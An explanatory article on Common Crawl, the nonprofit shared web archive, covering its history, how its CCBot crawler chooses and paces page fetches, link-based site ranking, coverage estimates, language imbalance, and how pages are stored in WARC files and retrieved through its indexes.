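# Common Crawl as a shared web archive: collecting pages once, reusing them many times, and who benefits

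## What Common Crawl is and what a shared crawl does

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit organisation that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and publishes each copy as a dated snapshot that anyone can download for free. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and its collection goes back to 2008. The latest snapshot, described in Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.2 billion pages. For most of its history, its users were mainly researchers studying language, spam and the structure of the web. Since about 2020, the best-known users have been companies and research groups that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

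Common Crawl is a shared crawl. It publishes one collection of web pages so that many people can work from the same copies instead of each fetching the pages from the original sites. In principle, this saves websites a good deal of traffic and users a good deal of work. The actual savings depend on what Common Crawl collects, who uses it, and whether site owners are willing to take part.

### How a crawler works

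When someone opens a web page, their browser sends a request to the site's server, a computer that sends back the page. A crawler is a program that makes the same kind of request automatically, for page after page, and saves the responses. Despite its name, a crawler stays on its own machine and doesn't move from site to site, as Brian Hayes points out in *Crawling toward a Wiser Web* (American Scientist, 2015).

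Hayes gives a version of the procedure that a patient person could follow by hand. The person keeps two lists of addresses, one for pages to fetch and one for pages already seen, and puts a few starting addresses on the to-do list. They fetch the first page on that list, save a copy, and add each address it links to unless the address is already on one of the lists. They then move the fetched page to the "seen" list and repeat the process until the to-do list is empty. At that point they have a copy of every page that can be reached by following links from the starting pages.

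This simple method doesn't work on the real web. Some regions have no links leading in from elsewhere, so a crawler that starts outside them never finds them. Many pages are spam. Some sites generate a practically endless supply of pages. Hayes mentions sites with a separate page for every whole number up to 10^15, which could keep a crawler following links for thousands of years. A working crawler therefore needs rules about which links to follow and when to stop, and those rules affect which pages it collects. Robert Meusel and colleagues at the University of Mannheim found that more than half the pages in Common Crawl's 2012 data belonged to a single core, where a reader could get from any page to any other by clicking links. In later Common Crawl data, collected from a different list of starting addresses, the core held only 19 percent of the pages.

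Site owners can use robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site, to tell each crawler by name which parts of the site it may fetch. Common Crawl's crawler is named CCBot, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the two lines that tell it not to fetch anything from a site: `User-agent: CCBot`, followed by `Disallow: /`.

A robots.txt file is only a request, and it works when a crawler's operators choose to honour it. Common Crawl does so as a matter of policy, but many others do not. In *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge*, Corbet (2025) reports that most of the programs then collecting text from LWN, the Linux news site he edits, never checked robots.txt, and that most were built to look like ordinary readers. A refusal in robots.txt therefore mainly blocks crawlers that identify themselves and follow the rules, such as Common Crawl's CCBot.

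### Private indexes and the Wayback Machine

Search engines have long run their own crawls. When someone types a query, the engine looks the words up in an index that the company built in advance from its stored copy of the web. Kleppmann (2014) points out in *Wouldn't it be fun to build your own Google?* that outsiders can make individual queries but have no bulk access to the data.

That is an obstacle for anyone who wants to do something other than search. Hayes wanted to know how often numbers of different sizes appear on web pages, so he typed numbers into a search engine and noted how many results it reported. The counts were hard to interpret without knowing how the engine treats numbers. Willem Robert van Hage and colleagues instead ran their own number-finding program over Common Crawl's copies. They found that a number's frequency is inversely proportional to its size, with anomalies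 such as a spike at 2012, the year of the data.

Elbaz co-founded Applied Semantics, the company behind the AdSense advertising system, which Google bought in 2003, and he then worked at Google until 2007. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, quotes him explaining that he left out of concern that Google could become a "monopoly of innovation" because of the data it held. He also told MIT Technology Review, in *A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google* (2013), that he had noticed researchers with new ideas about web data felt they had to take jobs at Google to test them. Nova Spivack, an early board member, reasoned in *Announcing Common Crawl* that Google and Microsoft were unlikely to open their indexes because that would mean giving their most valuable asset to potential competitors. These concerns are why Common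 Crawl was set up as a nonprofit.

The Internet Archive, another nonprofit, dates from 1996 and was already copying the web when Common Crawl began. Its Wayback Machine lets a visitor enter an address, pick a date, and see something close to what a reader saw that day, such as a newspaper's front page. Common Crawl is poorly suited to this because it keeps the text and code of pages but rarely the images, packs pages together in large files meant for programs, and takes only some of the pages on any site. But anyone can run an analysis over all of its data at once, so a linguist could count a phrase across a billion pages. The Wayback Machine did not allow this, as MIT Technology Review noted in 2013.

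Common Crawl's collection is a sample of the web, though neither its size nor the organisation's own language makes this obvious. The organisation's FAQ page describes its mission as providing "a copy of the Internet" and its dataset as "a sample of the web". Its main crawl engineer told Baack that the claim to hold the entire web is "absolutely not true", and that the share it holds is very small.

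### From research archive to AI training text

Common Crawl started crawling in 2008, but outsiders had to wait three years for the data. Card, in *financing common crawl*, examined old versions of its website. In March 2008 the site had little more than a mission statement and some answers for site owners who had noticed an unfamiliar crawler in their logs. By October 2011 it offered the data through Amazon's cloud service. The following month, Common Crawl (2011) announced a collection of about 5 billion pages.

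One commenter was unimpressed by the size of the collection, since Google knew of a trillion addresses. Common Crawl replied in *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) that it was "not trying to replace Google". It knew of 15 billion addresses and had left out 10 billion that it judged much less important. The same post estimated that running one simple program over the whole collection would cost about $150 in rented computing. A student could just about afford that, but could not afford to collect the 5 billion pages.

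Most early users were start-ups and academics. TinEye, a search engine that finds images similar to one the user supplies, used early Common Crawl data to get started. A programmer used the data to estimate that about 22 percent of web pages connect to Facebook, and later won funding for a company called Lucky Oyster. Linguists were especially interested in the data. Jason Smith of Johns Hopkins University and five colleagues extracted 34 million pairs of matching sentences, each pair in English and one of 18 other languages, for use in machine translation. In 2015 the project's website listed more than 30 publications based on the data. Today Common Crawl counts over 12,000 research papers that cite it.

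Language models then created much greater demand for web text. In pretraining, the first stage of building such a model, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. The model learns vocabulary, grammar and many facts this way, but it needs far more text than curated collections such as Wikipedia or the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg can supply. Developers do use these collections, but Baack found that most consider them too small and too uniform on their own and add text from the wider web.

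Common Crawl's archive is almost entirely text from billions of different web addresses, which made it the obvious source for developers who needed text. It also contains menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and hate speech, so developers filter it before use. Other developers can then reuse the cleaned collection, called a derived dataset.

The earliest large language model trained on Common Crawl that Card knows of is Grover, a 2019 system for generating and detecting fake news. That same year, Google made the C4 dataset from a single Common Crawl snapshot and trained its T5 models on it. By Baack's account, filtered Common Crawl text supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens in the training data for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. Other developers followed, some of them out of habit. BigScience, an open research collaboration, included a filtered version in its training collection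 partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable.

At least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive, according to Common Crawl's summary of Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). It is harder to establish how much the strongest current models depend on it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) calls Common Crawl central to most AI training efforts, but it cites works from 2020 to 2024 for this claim, and OpenAI and Meta had stopped disclosing their training data by the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2.

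Around the time of GPT-3, Common Crawl had one employee, and Elbaz was its only funder. Its director told Baack in 2023 that it had been "kind of a sleepy project" for its first 15 years. Rich Skrenta became executive director that year. He had created Blekko, a search engine that gave Common Crawl some of its data in 2012 to help it avoid spam. Common Crawl now has about 18 staff.

### One fetch, many users

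If ten users need the same page, one crawler can fetch it and share the copy, so the site answers one request instead of ten. Whoever stores the copy handles the remaining traffic. The users also don't have to build and run their own crawlers. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a researcher may need a billion pages before a study can start, and that collecting them is a lot of work.

Corbet complains of the opposite of a shared crawl at his site, LWN, where operators collect the same pages separately. The site holds more than 750,000 articles, comments and other items, and taking all of them generates a great deal of traffic. Some operators take everything again in case something has changed. An unknown number of others do the same, and Corbet says they do not seem to share what they collect.

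A shared crawl reduces the load on websites only under two conditions. First, the ten users must otherwise have been about to crawl the page themselves. Many of the academics and small developers who use Common Crawl could never have run their own crawl, so their use of the archive, however valuable, takes no load off any server. Second, the users must accept the shared copy in place of a fresh one. A developer who wants all of LWN, or yesterday's comments, will not find them in a monthly sample and still has a reason to go to the site. The companies that want the most data are also the ones best able to collect it themselves. Baack lists Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI among those that run their own crawlers. If they keep fetching everything regardless, CCBot's requests add to theirs.

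Three parties have a stake in the arrangement: the sites, the archive and the archive's users. They want different things from it.

Site owners pay to answer requests, and in return most want readers, income or a say in how others use their work. A shared crawl may reduce that cost, but owners can't see who eventually uses their pages, because their logs show only CCBot. An owner can refuse OpenAI's own crawler by name in robots.txt, but has no equivalent way to refuse one user of Common Crawl and admit another. Common Crawl's *What is a Crawler?* warns that blocking CCBot keeps a site's pages from people building search indexes as well as from people training models. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' material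 and remove what it already had.

Common Crawl's staff are reluctant to remove pages because the archive is meant to be broad and open. The director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in a country needs the hate speech left in. He thinks it is wrong to remove pages to change what a language model does, and that unwanted material should be dealt with "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

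Users want plenty of recent text at little cost, but their other needs differ. Spam is a nuisance to someone training a language model but essential to someone building a spam filter. Users have no dealings with the sites whose pages they download and pay none of the cost of serving those pages. But they depend on the sites continuing to let CCBot in, and Baack reported that by 2024 a growing number of rights holders, including the New York Times, were blocking it from most or all of their pages.

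## Choosing pages and fetching them without overloading sites

Common Crawl never fetches every page it finds. In 2023 a typical monthly crawl collected 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different URLs (web addresses), according to *Common Crawl*, a lecture by one of the organisation's engineers (Nagel, 2023). Common Crawl therefore has to decide how many pages to take from each site and which ones, then fetch them slowly enough not to overload the sites.

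### From known URLs to a new snapshot

In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Thrush (2022) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how pages get into a snapshot, and Sebastian Nagel described the procedure. It starts with a database of known URLs, the CrawlDb. For each URL, the CrawlDb records a score, the date and result of the last fetch, and the date when Common Crawl last found a link to the page. In 2023 the database held 25 billion URLs and cost about $40 a month to store.

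New URLs come from three places. About 4 billion are a sample of the links in the preceding monthly crawl. Another 4 billion come from sitemaps, files in which sites list their own pages. The remaining 1.5 billion come from a small crawl that Common Crawl runs in one day just before the main one, starting from the home pages of 40 million sites. If a URL has not turned up anywhere for 13 months, the software deletes it.

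A program then draws up the fetch list, the URLs that CCBot will try over the next two weeks. It gives each URL a number, starting from the page's score, which depends largely on how well other sites link to its site. It adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the URL is new. It subtracts a little for every day since a link to the page last turned up, and a set amount if the last fetch found the page missing or unchanged. URLs below a threshold drop out. A few pages with very high scores therefore appear in nearly every snapshot, while an ordinary page gains points each day until it makes the list.

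The program also limits how much it takes from each host (a full site name, such as blog.example.org) and each registered domain (the name the owner bought, such as example.org). In 2022 a top-ranked domain could supply up to 35 million URLs, with no more than 150,000 from any one host. A domain at the bottom of the ranking, or one that Common Crawl had never seen, could supply 1,000. Limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale.

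This is a stratified sample in which each registered domain is a group, and its rank determines how many pages Common Crawl draws from it. Nagel described it this way when Allison (2024) raised the question in *URL seeds?*. He added that only the weights and thresholds had changed, so the exact limits may be different from those in 2022.

The program cuts the finished list into 100 segments, which CCBot fetches one after another over about 14 days. Forty tasks work on each segment at the same time, but all of a host's URLs in that segment go to the same task so that it can enforce a wait between requests to the host. If two tasks shared a host, the site would receive requests twice as often, even if each task kept to the wait.

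Many attempts to fetch a page fail. In 2023, Nagel described a fetch list of 4 billion URLs on 60 million hosts, from which CCBot fetched 3 billion pages on 45 million hosts. Some of the other pages had moved or disappeared, and robots.txt disallowed some. Others were lost to network faults or to failures of Common Crawl's rented machines, which it chooses because they are cheap.

Finally, the results go into the CrawlDb, and a sample of the links on the new pages is added to the known URLs. CCBot doesn't follow those links immediately, because Nutch, the open-source crawling software it runs on, fixes the list of URLs to fetch in advance. Common Crawl named this as a drawback after switching to Nutch. It works poorly for news, because a story published during a crawl usually isn't collected until the next one. Since 2016 Common Crawl has run a separate news crawler that follows news feeds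 and publishes continuously.

Outsiders can't fully check the page selection. The CrawlDb is not public, as Nagel told Hugo in *Mixture of questions* (2023), and it includes URLs that CCBot has never tried to fetch.

### How harmonic centrality ranks a site

The ranks used to set the limits come from a map of links that Common Crawl calls a web graph. Each node is a host or a registered domain, and an arrow from one node to another means a page on the first links to a page on the second. The latest graph combines three monthly crawls and has 250.6 million hosts and 2.2 billion links between them, according to Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs September, October, and November 2026* (2026).

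Harmonic centrality measures how close a host is to all the hosts that can reach it by links. The distance d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that a reader must follow to get from host y to host x. The harmonic centrality of x is the sum of 1 divided by that distance, over every other host that can reach x:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

A host that can't reach x adds nothing. Suppose there are five hosts and four links: E links to A, A links to C, B links to C, and C links to D.

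| Host | Hosts that can reach it, with distance | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| A | E (1) | 1 |
| B | none | 0 |
| C | A (1), B (1), E (2) | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| D | C (1), A (2), B (2), E (3) | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 2.33 |
| E | none | 0 |

A and D each have one incoming link, but D scores more than twice as high because its link comes from C, which several hosts can reach. A link from a well-connected site raises a host's score much more than a link from an isolated one.

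Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, who developed the software that computes the ranks, define the measure by incoming paths. Common Crawl reversed the direction in a blog post, writing that a high-scoring domain "can reach many other domains through fewer link hops". On that reading, E would come first in the example, with a score of 1.83, although nobody links to it, and any site owner could climb the ranking by adding links to popular sites.

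Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality alongside PageRank, a measure that scores a site by the number and quality of the links pointing to it. Nagel considers harmonic centrality harder for spammers to manipulate, but spam still gets through. In October 2017, CCBot fetched 56 million pages from a cluster of spam sites, 1.5 percent of that crawl. Links on those pages led to 2.5 billion more subdomains. Each subdomain adds work for a crawler because it requires its own address lookup and its own request for robots.txt.

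Common Crawl limits the number of subdomains it visits per domain. Its engineers also look for domains with a low rank and a suspiciously large number of subdomains or outgoing links. Blogspot has more than 5 million subdomains, but it isn't treated as suspicious because it ranked 24th among all domains.

### Pacing the requests

The November 2026 crawl collected 2.20 billion pages in 14 days, or about 1,800 a second. Each site should receive only a small fraction of these requests, because CCBot spreads them over tens of millions of hosts. By default it waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, and in 2023 Nagel gave the minimum as five seconds. At that pace, a host receives at most 17,280 requests a day. Fetching the 150,000 pages that a top-ranked host could supply would take almost nine of the crawl's 14 days.

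CCBot waits longer between requests to a site if the server returns status code 429, which means the client has sent too many requests, or a code from 500 to 599, which indicates a server error. If the errors continue, it lengthens the wait again. Site owners can also ask for a longer wait in robots.txt.

Two other features reduce the amount of data a site has to send. CCBot accepts compressed pages, and it can make conditional requests, which fetch a page only if it has changed since a given date. If it hasn't, the server sends only a short "not modified" reply. The server still has to answer each request, so Common Crawl also tries to make fewer of them. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change.

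Common Crawl promises in its FAQ that CCBot will never slow a server down for other users. The waiting rule can't guarantee that, since it applies to each host separately. One machine may serve hundreds of small sites under different names, and CCBot could send requests to several of them at once.

Unlike a browser, CCBot doesn't log in or send cookies. It also doesn't use residential proxies, the home internet connections that let some scrapers pass for ordinary readers.

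CCBot also appears not to run scripts, the small programs that many pages need to display their contents. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (2026) states that it never does. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, implied the same in his answer to Nayak's *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (2025). He wrote that some paywalls work only if the visitor's browser runs scripts, and that on such a site CCBot "will have no idea that there is a paywall" unless robots.txt keeps it out. An article behind that kind of paywall can therefore end up in the archive in full. If a page uses scripts to load its text, however, the archive may hold almost none of that text.

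### What one snapshot holds

CCBot collected the November 2026 snapshot between 6 and 19 November. It contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts under 34.2 million registered domains, an average of about 53 pages per host. According to Common Crawl, no earlier crawl had visited 767.9 million of the URLs, or 35 percent.

A URL that is new to a crawler may lead to a page it has already collected. Suganthan Mohanadasan, who wrote the Search Engine Journal article, found that CCBot had reached one of his articles through a newsletter and stored it under an address that included the newsletter's tracking codes. A crawler treats that address as a different URL from the article's normal one.

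Common Crawl advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month on its home page, but its recent releases are smaller. The October snapshot held 2.16 billion pages, new and old together, according to Common Crawl, and the November snapshot added well under a billion new URLs. The crawl has shrunk since 2023, when Nagel reported 3 billion pages from 35 million domains. The number of domains has hardly changed, so Common Crawl now takes fewer pages from each.

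Individual sites can differ widely from the average of 53 pages per host. Search Engine Journal estimated that the July 2026 snapshot held about 3.7 million pages from wikipedia.org. The same snapshot held 55 pages from Mohanadasan's site, up from two in a snapshot a year earlier. In July 2026, CCBot captured 42 of the 97 pages listed in his sitemap.

A single snapshot also contains only part of what the archive holds of a site. A page that never changes may be missing from the latest snapshot because CCBot already collected a good copy in an earlier one. Anyone who wants as much of a site as possible has to combine many snapshots.

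### Estimating how much the crawler reaches

Nobody can calculate Common Crawl's share of the web by dividing 2.20 billion by the total number of pages, because there is no definite total. Common Crawl's director told Baack that the web is "practically infinite". Michael Paris, an engineer at Common Crawl, and his co-authors have tried a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and catch another batch. If few fish in the second batch are marked, the lake must hold many more fish than the ecologists caught.

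Web pages disappear and new ones appear between crawls, so a page absent from a later crawl may be gone, or the crawler may have missed it. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) separates these two possibilities with a simple model. Each crawl draws a random share c of a population, and between one crawl and the next a share α of the population survives while new items replace the rest.

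Suppose an item appears in one crawl. The chance that it still exists Δt crawls later is α multiplied by itself Δt times, or α^Δt. If it does still exist, the later crawl picks it with probability c. The expected share of the first crawl that turns up again is therefore

g = c·α^Δt

If c is 0.5 and α is 0.9, the overlap is 45 percent after one crawl, 40.5 percent after two and about 17 percent after ten. These points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives α, the survival rate. The line's value at a gap of zero gives c, because two random samples taken at the same moment would differ only because of what each had missed.

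The method worked well on 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. Paris and colleagues estimated that each crawl held 46 percent of the pages it could reach and that 73 percent of pages survived from one year to the next.

Common Crawl's own data fit the model less well. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, examined which registered domains appeared in 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. They measured the overlap between pairs of crawls and the total number of different domains seen as the crawls accumulated. Under the model, both measurements should give the same c and α, but they gave different values. The overlap suggested a stable population because it depends mainly on domains that keep coming back, while the running total, which depends on domains that appear for the first time, suggested much more turnover.

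The researchers concluded that they were looking at two populations. One is a core of domains that always exist and that every crawl includes. The other is a shell of domains that come and go, with a coverage rate cₛ and a survival rate αₛ of its own. If κ is the core's share, the formula becomes

g = κ + (1 − κ)·cₛ·αₛ^Δt

The overlap then levels off at κ as the gap grows, instead of falling towards zero. κ is about 0.4 in both measurements, which Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees* describes as a core of roughly 40 percent of all domains.

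That figure is uncertain. The overlap is a share of one crawl, so it should level off at the core's share of a crawl, but the formula uses the core's share of the whole population. The core's share of a crawl is larger, because a crawl includes all of the core but only part of the shell. Suppose the core is 25 domains out of 100 and a crawl catches half of the other 75. The crawl then holds 62.5 domains on average, and the core makes up 40 percent of them. The running total doesn't have this problem and also gave about 0.4, but the researchers consider it the looser of the two estimates of κ. Common Crawl clearly has a large stable core, though it may be smaller than 40 percent of the domains within reach.

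Paris and colleagues also put c at about 0.78 for Common Crawl's domains. The model's population includes only the domains that Common Crawl's selection rules allow CCBot to reach, so this figure doesn't mean that the archive covers 78 percent of the web. A newspaper that has always refused CCBot is outside that population, so its absence doesn't lower the figure. If Common Crawl stopped visiting obscure sites, c would probably go up even though the archive would be worse. A domain counts as covered if CCBot captured even one page from it, so Wikipedia and a site with one captured page count equally.

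According to Nagel's figures, the 2023 fetch list covered 45 million domains, and CCBot fetched pages from 35 million of them, which is also 78 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but it is about what one would expect if c mostly measures how often Common Crawl succeeds with the sites it has already decided to visit.

### Languages and regions with thin coverage

English made up 46.6 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's 2022 data, up from 44 percent in 2018. German made up 5.6 percent and Chinese 4.7 percent, although roughly a fifth of the world's internet users live in China. Malayalam, an Indian language with about 35 million speakers, made up 0.021 percent. Finnish, with about 5 million speakers, had 19 times as many pages.

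Those shares alone don't show that the crawler causes the imbalance, since people publish far more web pages in some languages than in others. But Nagel gave several reasons to think Common Crawl collects too much English. CCBot's requests list English as the preferred language, so a site with several versions may send the English one. CCBot also runs from a data centre in Virginia, and some sites choose a language based on the visitor's apparent location.

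CCBot can also fetch more pages from nearby servers, because they answer faster. An average page from a .us site took 0.9 seconds to arrive, compared with nearly 2 seconds for one from Vietnam or Iran. The effect is probably modest, because with a five-second wait after each page, crawling a Vietnamese site would take about 18 percent longer per page than crawling an American one.

The ranking may do more to keep coverage of some regions thin. Harmonic centrality gives higher ranks to sites that many others can reach by links. Sites in a small language may link mostly to one another and receive few links from outside, which would give each a low rank and a small page limit. Nagel's figures don't test this, and separating it from the other causes would require comparing the crawl with an independent list of sites in the language.

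Common Crawl has tried to correct the imbalance toward English through its Web Languages Project, which since December 2024 has invited speakers of other languages to submit URLs for its crawler, CCBot, to visit (Common Crawl, *About*). By June 2026 the English share had fallen to roughly 41 percent, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026). The project may have contributed, but the fall could equally reflect changes in which sites admit CCBot, since many of the large publishers that block it publish in English.

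## Storing pages in WARC files and finding one again

A company building a language model may want all 2.2 billion pages of a Common Crawl snapshot, while a historian may want a single page from 2019. To serve both from the same files, Common Crawl packs the pages fetched by CCBot into 100,000 large archive files and publishes an index that gives the position of each page.

### What a WARC file holds

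The files use WARC (Web ARChive), the standard format for web archives. The Internet Archive had stored its crawls since 1996 in a simpler format, ARC, which put a one-line description in front of each page. The International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), a group of national libraries and other archives that includes the Internet Archive, extended ARC into WARC. WARC became an international standard, ISO 28500, in 2009. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists it as the library's preferred format for web archives. Common Crawl switched from ARC to WARC in 2013.

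IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0* defines a WARC file as a series of records. Each record has a header, a blank line and a block of content. The first line of the header gives the format version, and the lines below it are named fields. Every record must have a type, a unique ID, a date and the length of its block. The format defines eight record types.

| Record type | What it holds |
|---|---|
| warcinfo | Details of the crawl, such as the software and its operator |
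| request | The request that the crawler sent |
| response | The server's full reply |
| metadata | Further facts about another record, such as how long the fetch took |
| revisit | A note that the crawler went back to a page and found it unchanged |
| conversion | The content of another record in a different format |
| resource | A file on its own, such as one that a library received by email |
| continuation | The rest of a record that was too big for one file |

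A Common Crawl WARC file begins with a warcinfo record. After that, each page has a request, a response and a metadata record, in that order.

Here is an invented response record for a café's web page. The labels on the right are not part of the record, and the ID, checksum and page address are shortened.

```
WARC/1.0                                   format and version
WARC-Type: response                        type of record
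WARC-Date: 2026-11-09T08:15:30Z            when the fetch began
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:5f0c...>         unique ID
WARC-Target-URI: example.org/cafe          page that CCBot asked for
WARC-IP-Address: 192.0.2.10                server that replied
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha1:7QXM...          checksum of the page
Content-Type: application/http             kind of content in the block
Content-Length: 112                        bytes in the block

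blank line: the header ends
HTTP/1.1 200 OK                            server's reply: success
Content-Type: text/html                    server's reply: a web page
Content-Length: 48                         server's reply: bytes in the page

blank line: the page begins
<html><body><p>Open until six.</p></body></html>
```

The block is the server's whole 112-byte reply, including the 48-byte page. The checksum, which the format calls a digest, is a short code computed from the page's bytes. If one byte changes, so does the code, so anyone can recompute it to check that a copy is intact, or compare two codes to see whether two pages are identical. The checksum in the example covers only the page, because the rest of a reply often contains the time, which differs on every visit. Common Crawl also stores a second checksum for the whole block.

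Common Crawl's *Get Started* includes the record for Wikipedia's article on Saturn, captured in November 2024. The server's headers in that record include a cookie that places the visitor in Ashburn, Virginia, so sites can detect where CCBot connects from. Wikipedia sent the article as 113,487 compressed bytes. Common Crawl decompressed it to 634,511 bytes before storing it and recorded the compressed size in an extra header line.

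### Compressing one record at a time

Common Crawl compresses its WARC files with gzip, which saves space by replacing repeated text with references to earlier text. To read something in the middle of an ordinary gzip file, a program therefore has to unpack everything before it.

But a gzip file can also consist of many pieces, each compressed separately and joined end to end. IIPC recommends making every record a separate piece. A program can still unpack the whole file in one go, but it can also copy out and unpack a single record if it knows where the record starts and how long it is. The file compresses less well this way, since gzip can't take advantage of text repeated across records, such as a menu that appears on a thousand pages of the same site.

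Common Crawl gives these sizes for the November 2026 snapshot. A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 trillion bytes.

| Files | Number | Compressed size (TiB) |
|---|---|---|
| WARC (full records) | 100,000 | 87.78 |
| WAT (metadata and links) | 100,000 | 14.26 |
| WET (plain text) | 100,000 | 6.03 |
| Replies other than 200 | 100,000 | 2.75 |
| robots.txt files | 100,000 | 0.14 |
| URL index, sorted list | 302 | 0.23 |
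| URL index, columnar table | 900 | 0.21 |

The pages take up 382.14 TiB when unpacked, more than four times the size of the compressed WARC files. An average WARC file holds 22,000 pages and is about 965 MB, just under the 1 GB that the IIPC suggests as a practical size. An average page, together with its request and metadata records, takes up 44 KB compressed.

### The smaller files

Few users need everything in a WARC file, so Common Crawl makes two smaller versions from it. WAT files hold each page's title, the headers the server sent, and the links on the page with their types, but leave out the text. They are a sixth of the size of the WARC files and suit someone who wants to map how sites link to each other.

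WET files hold the plain text of each page. They come to about 3 KB a page, a fifteenth of the WARC size, and are the obvious starting point for anyone who only wants the words. They leave out images and all of the page's code, so a reader can no longer tell which words were a heading, a link or a cell in a table. They still include clutter such as menus. The WET record for the Saturn article begins with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and a long list of menu items, including "Donate", before the article itself. Each WET record gives the ID of the response record it came from, so a user who is unhappy with the extraction can go back to the original page and extract the text again.

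Common Crawl stores robots.txt files and replies with a status code other than 200 separately from ordinary pages. Code 200 marks a page sent successfully, while other codes mean, for example, that the page is missing (404) or has moved (301). Nagel (2016), in *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses*, explained that the non-200 replies are mostly automatic phrases such as "page not found" and are no use for studying language. However, a redirect from one site to another works like a link, so it belongs in a map of the web. The robots.txt files let programmers test their crawlers on millions of real examples, and they also record which sites were refusing which crawlers in a given month.

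### Fetching one page

To find a page, a user looks it up in Common Crawl's URL index. The index comes in two forms, and the one for looking up individual pages is called the CDXJ index. Each line describes one capture, and the lines are sorted by web address with the host name reversed, so Common Crawl's "Get Started" page appears under `org,commoncrawl)/get-started`. Reversing the name puts all the hosts of one domain next to each other. The index is compressed in blocks of 3,000 lines, so the index server can unpack just the part it needs.

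Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* works through a retrieval of that page from the October 2025 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2025-43.

1. The user sends the page's address to the index server and chooses a snapshot. The server returns two captures, made on 14 and 16 October.
2. The user picks the later one and reads three values from its line: the file name, the offset (160,581,106) and the length (12,695). The offset is the number of bytes in the file before the record starts.
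3. The user asks the download server for bytes 160,581,106 to 160,593,800 of that file. The last number is the offset plus the length, minus one, because the range includes both ends. This is a range request, a standard way to ask a web server for part of a file.
4. The server sends back 12,695 bytes. Gzip unpacks them into a complete response record with a block of 66,093 bytes.

The user can then check that the checksum in the record matches the one in the index, as it does here. The download was about 1/76,000 the size of an average WARC file, and no step involved a request to the site that published the page.

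Each snapshot has its own index, so someone who wants every copy of a page has to query the snapshots one at a time. Skeptric's *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl* points out that the index gives positions only in the WARC files. A user who wants the plain text of one page therefore has to extract it from the WARC record.

WARC can also be awkward for people who don't program. Common Crawl's *Introducing warc2zip*, from November 2026, gives the example of a historian who wants the PDFs from some government websites and would first have to learn the format and a Python library. warc2zip converts a WARC file into an ordinary ZIP archive.

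### Choosing between the index and the whole snapshot

Someone who wants all the pages in Malayalam doesn't know their addresses, so they can't look them up one by one. They can instead use the other form of the index, a columnar table. A columnar file stores all the addresses together, then all the languages, and so on, whereas an ordinary table file stores everything about one page before moving on to the next. A program looking for pages in one language can therefore read the language column and skip most of the others.

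Amazon's query service, Athena, can search the table and charges by the amount of data it reads. Common Crawl's *URL Index* put the cost of reading the whole table for one snapshot at about $1.50 in September 2025. Most queries cost much less. For example, a query that counted the pages on each .mt (Malta) domain read only 240 KB.

The query returns the file names, offsets and lengths of the matching pages, and the user fetches each page with a range request. If Malayalam's share is still what it was in 2022, the November 2026 snapshot holds about 460,000 pages in the language, or 20 GB if they are of average size. The snapshot's full set of WARC files is 96,500 GB.

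Range requests are inefficient when a user wants a large part of the data. Fetching half the pages in the November snapshot this way would take 1.1 billion requests, while downloading all the WARC files takes 100,000. Nagel (2025), in *Downloading the robots.txt files for all .com and .co.uk domains*, gave two examples that roughly indicate when to use each method. About 45 percent of the robots.txt records come from .com sites, so he advised downloading all the records and discarding those from other domains. For .co.uk sites, which account for under 2.5 percent, he advised using the columnar table and range requests.

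Scanning everything is slow on an ordinary connection. At one gigabit per second, the November WARC files would take about nine days to download and the WET files about 15 hours. A user who only needs a sample can download one of the snapshot's 100 segments, although some segments represent the whole better than others.

### Where to download the files

Amazon hosts the archive in its S3 storage service, in its northern Virginia region, under a sponsorship programme for open data. Users can rent computers in the same region and process the files there, which avoids moving them over the internet. This suits anyone who wants to scan a whole snapshot. S3 access requires an Amazon account, because Common Crawl (2022) ended anonymous access through S3 when the number of requests grew. The "Get Started" page still includes some older commands for anonymous access, which now fail with a "403 Forbidden"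 error.

Anyone can download the same files over HTTPS without an account. HTTPS also supports range requests, so it is the simplest choice for a few pages or files.

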